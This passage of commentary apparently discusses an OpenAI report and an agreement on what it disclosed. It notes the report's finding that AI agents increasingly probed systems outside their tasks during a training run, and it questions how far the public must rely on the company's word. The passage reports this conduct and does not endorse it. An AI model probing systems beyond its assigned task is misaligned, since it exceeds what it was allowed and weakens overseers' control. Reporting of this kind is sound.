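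This is a good defence of what the report contains, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what the agreement left out. OpenAI covers some of what was left out in its own report. For example, it found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model. Readers have to take the company's word for that. Before starting the same agents again, an operator would most need to know whether they would do something worse elsewhere.
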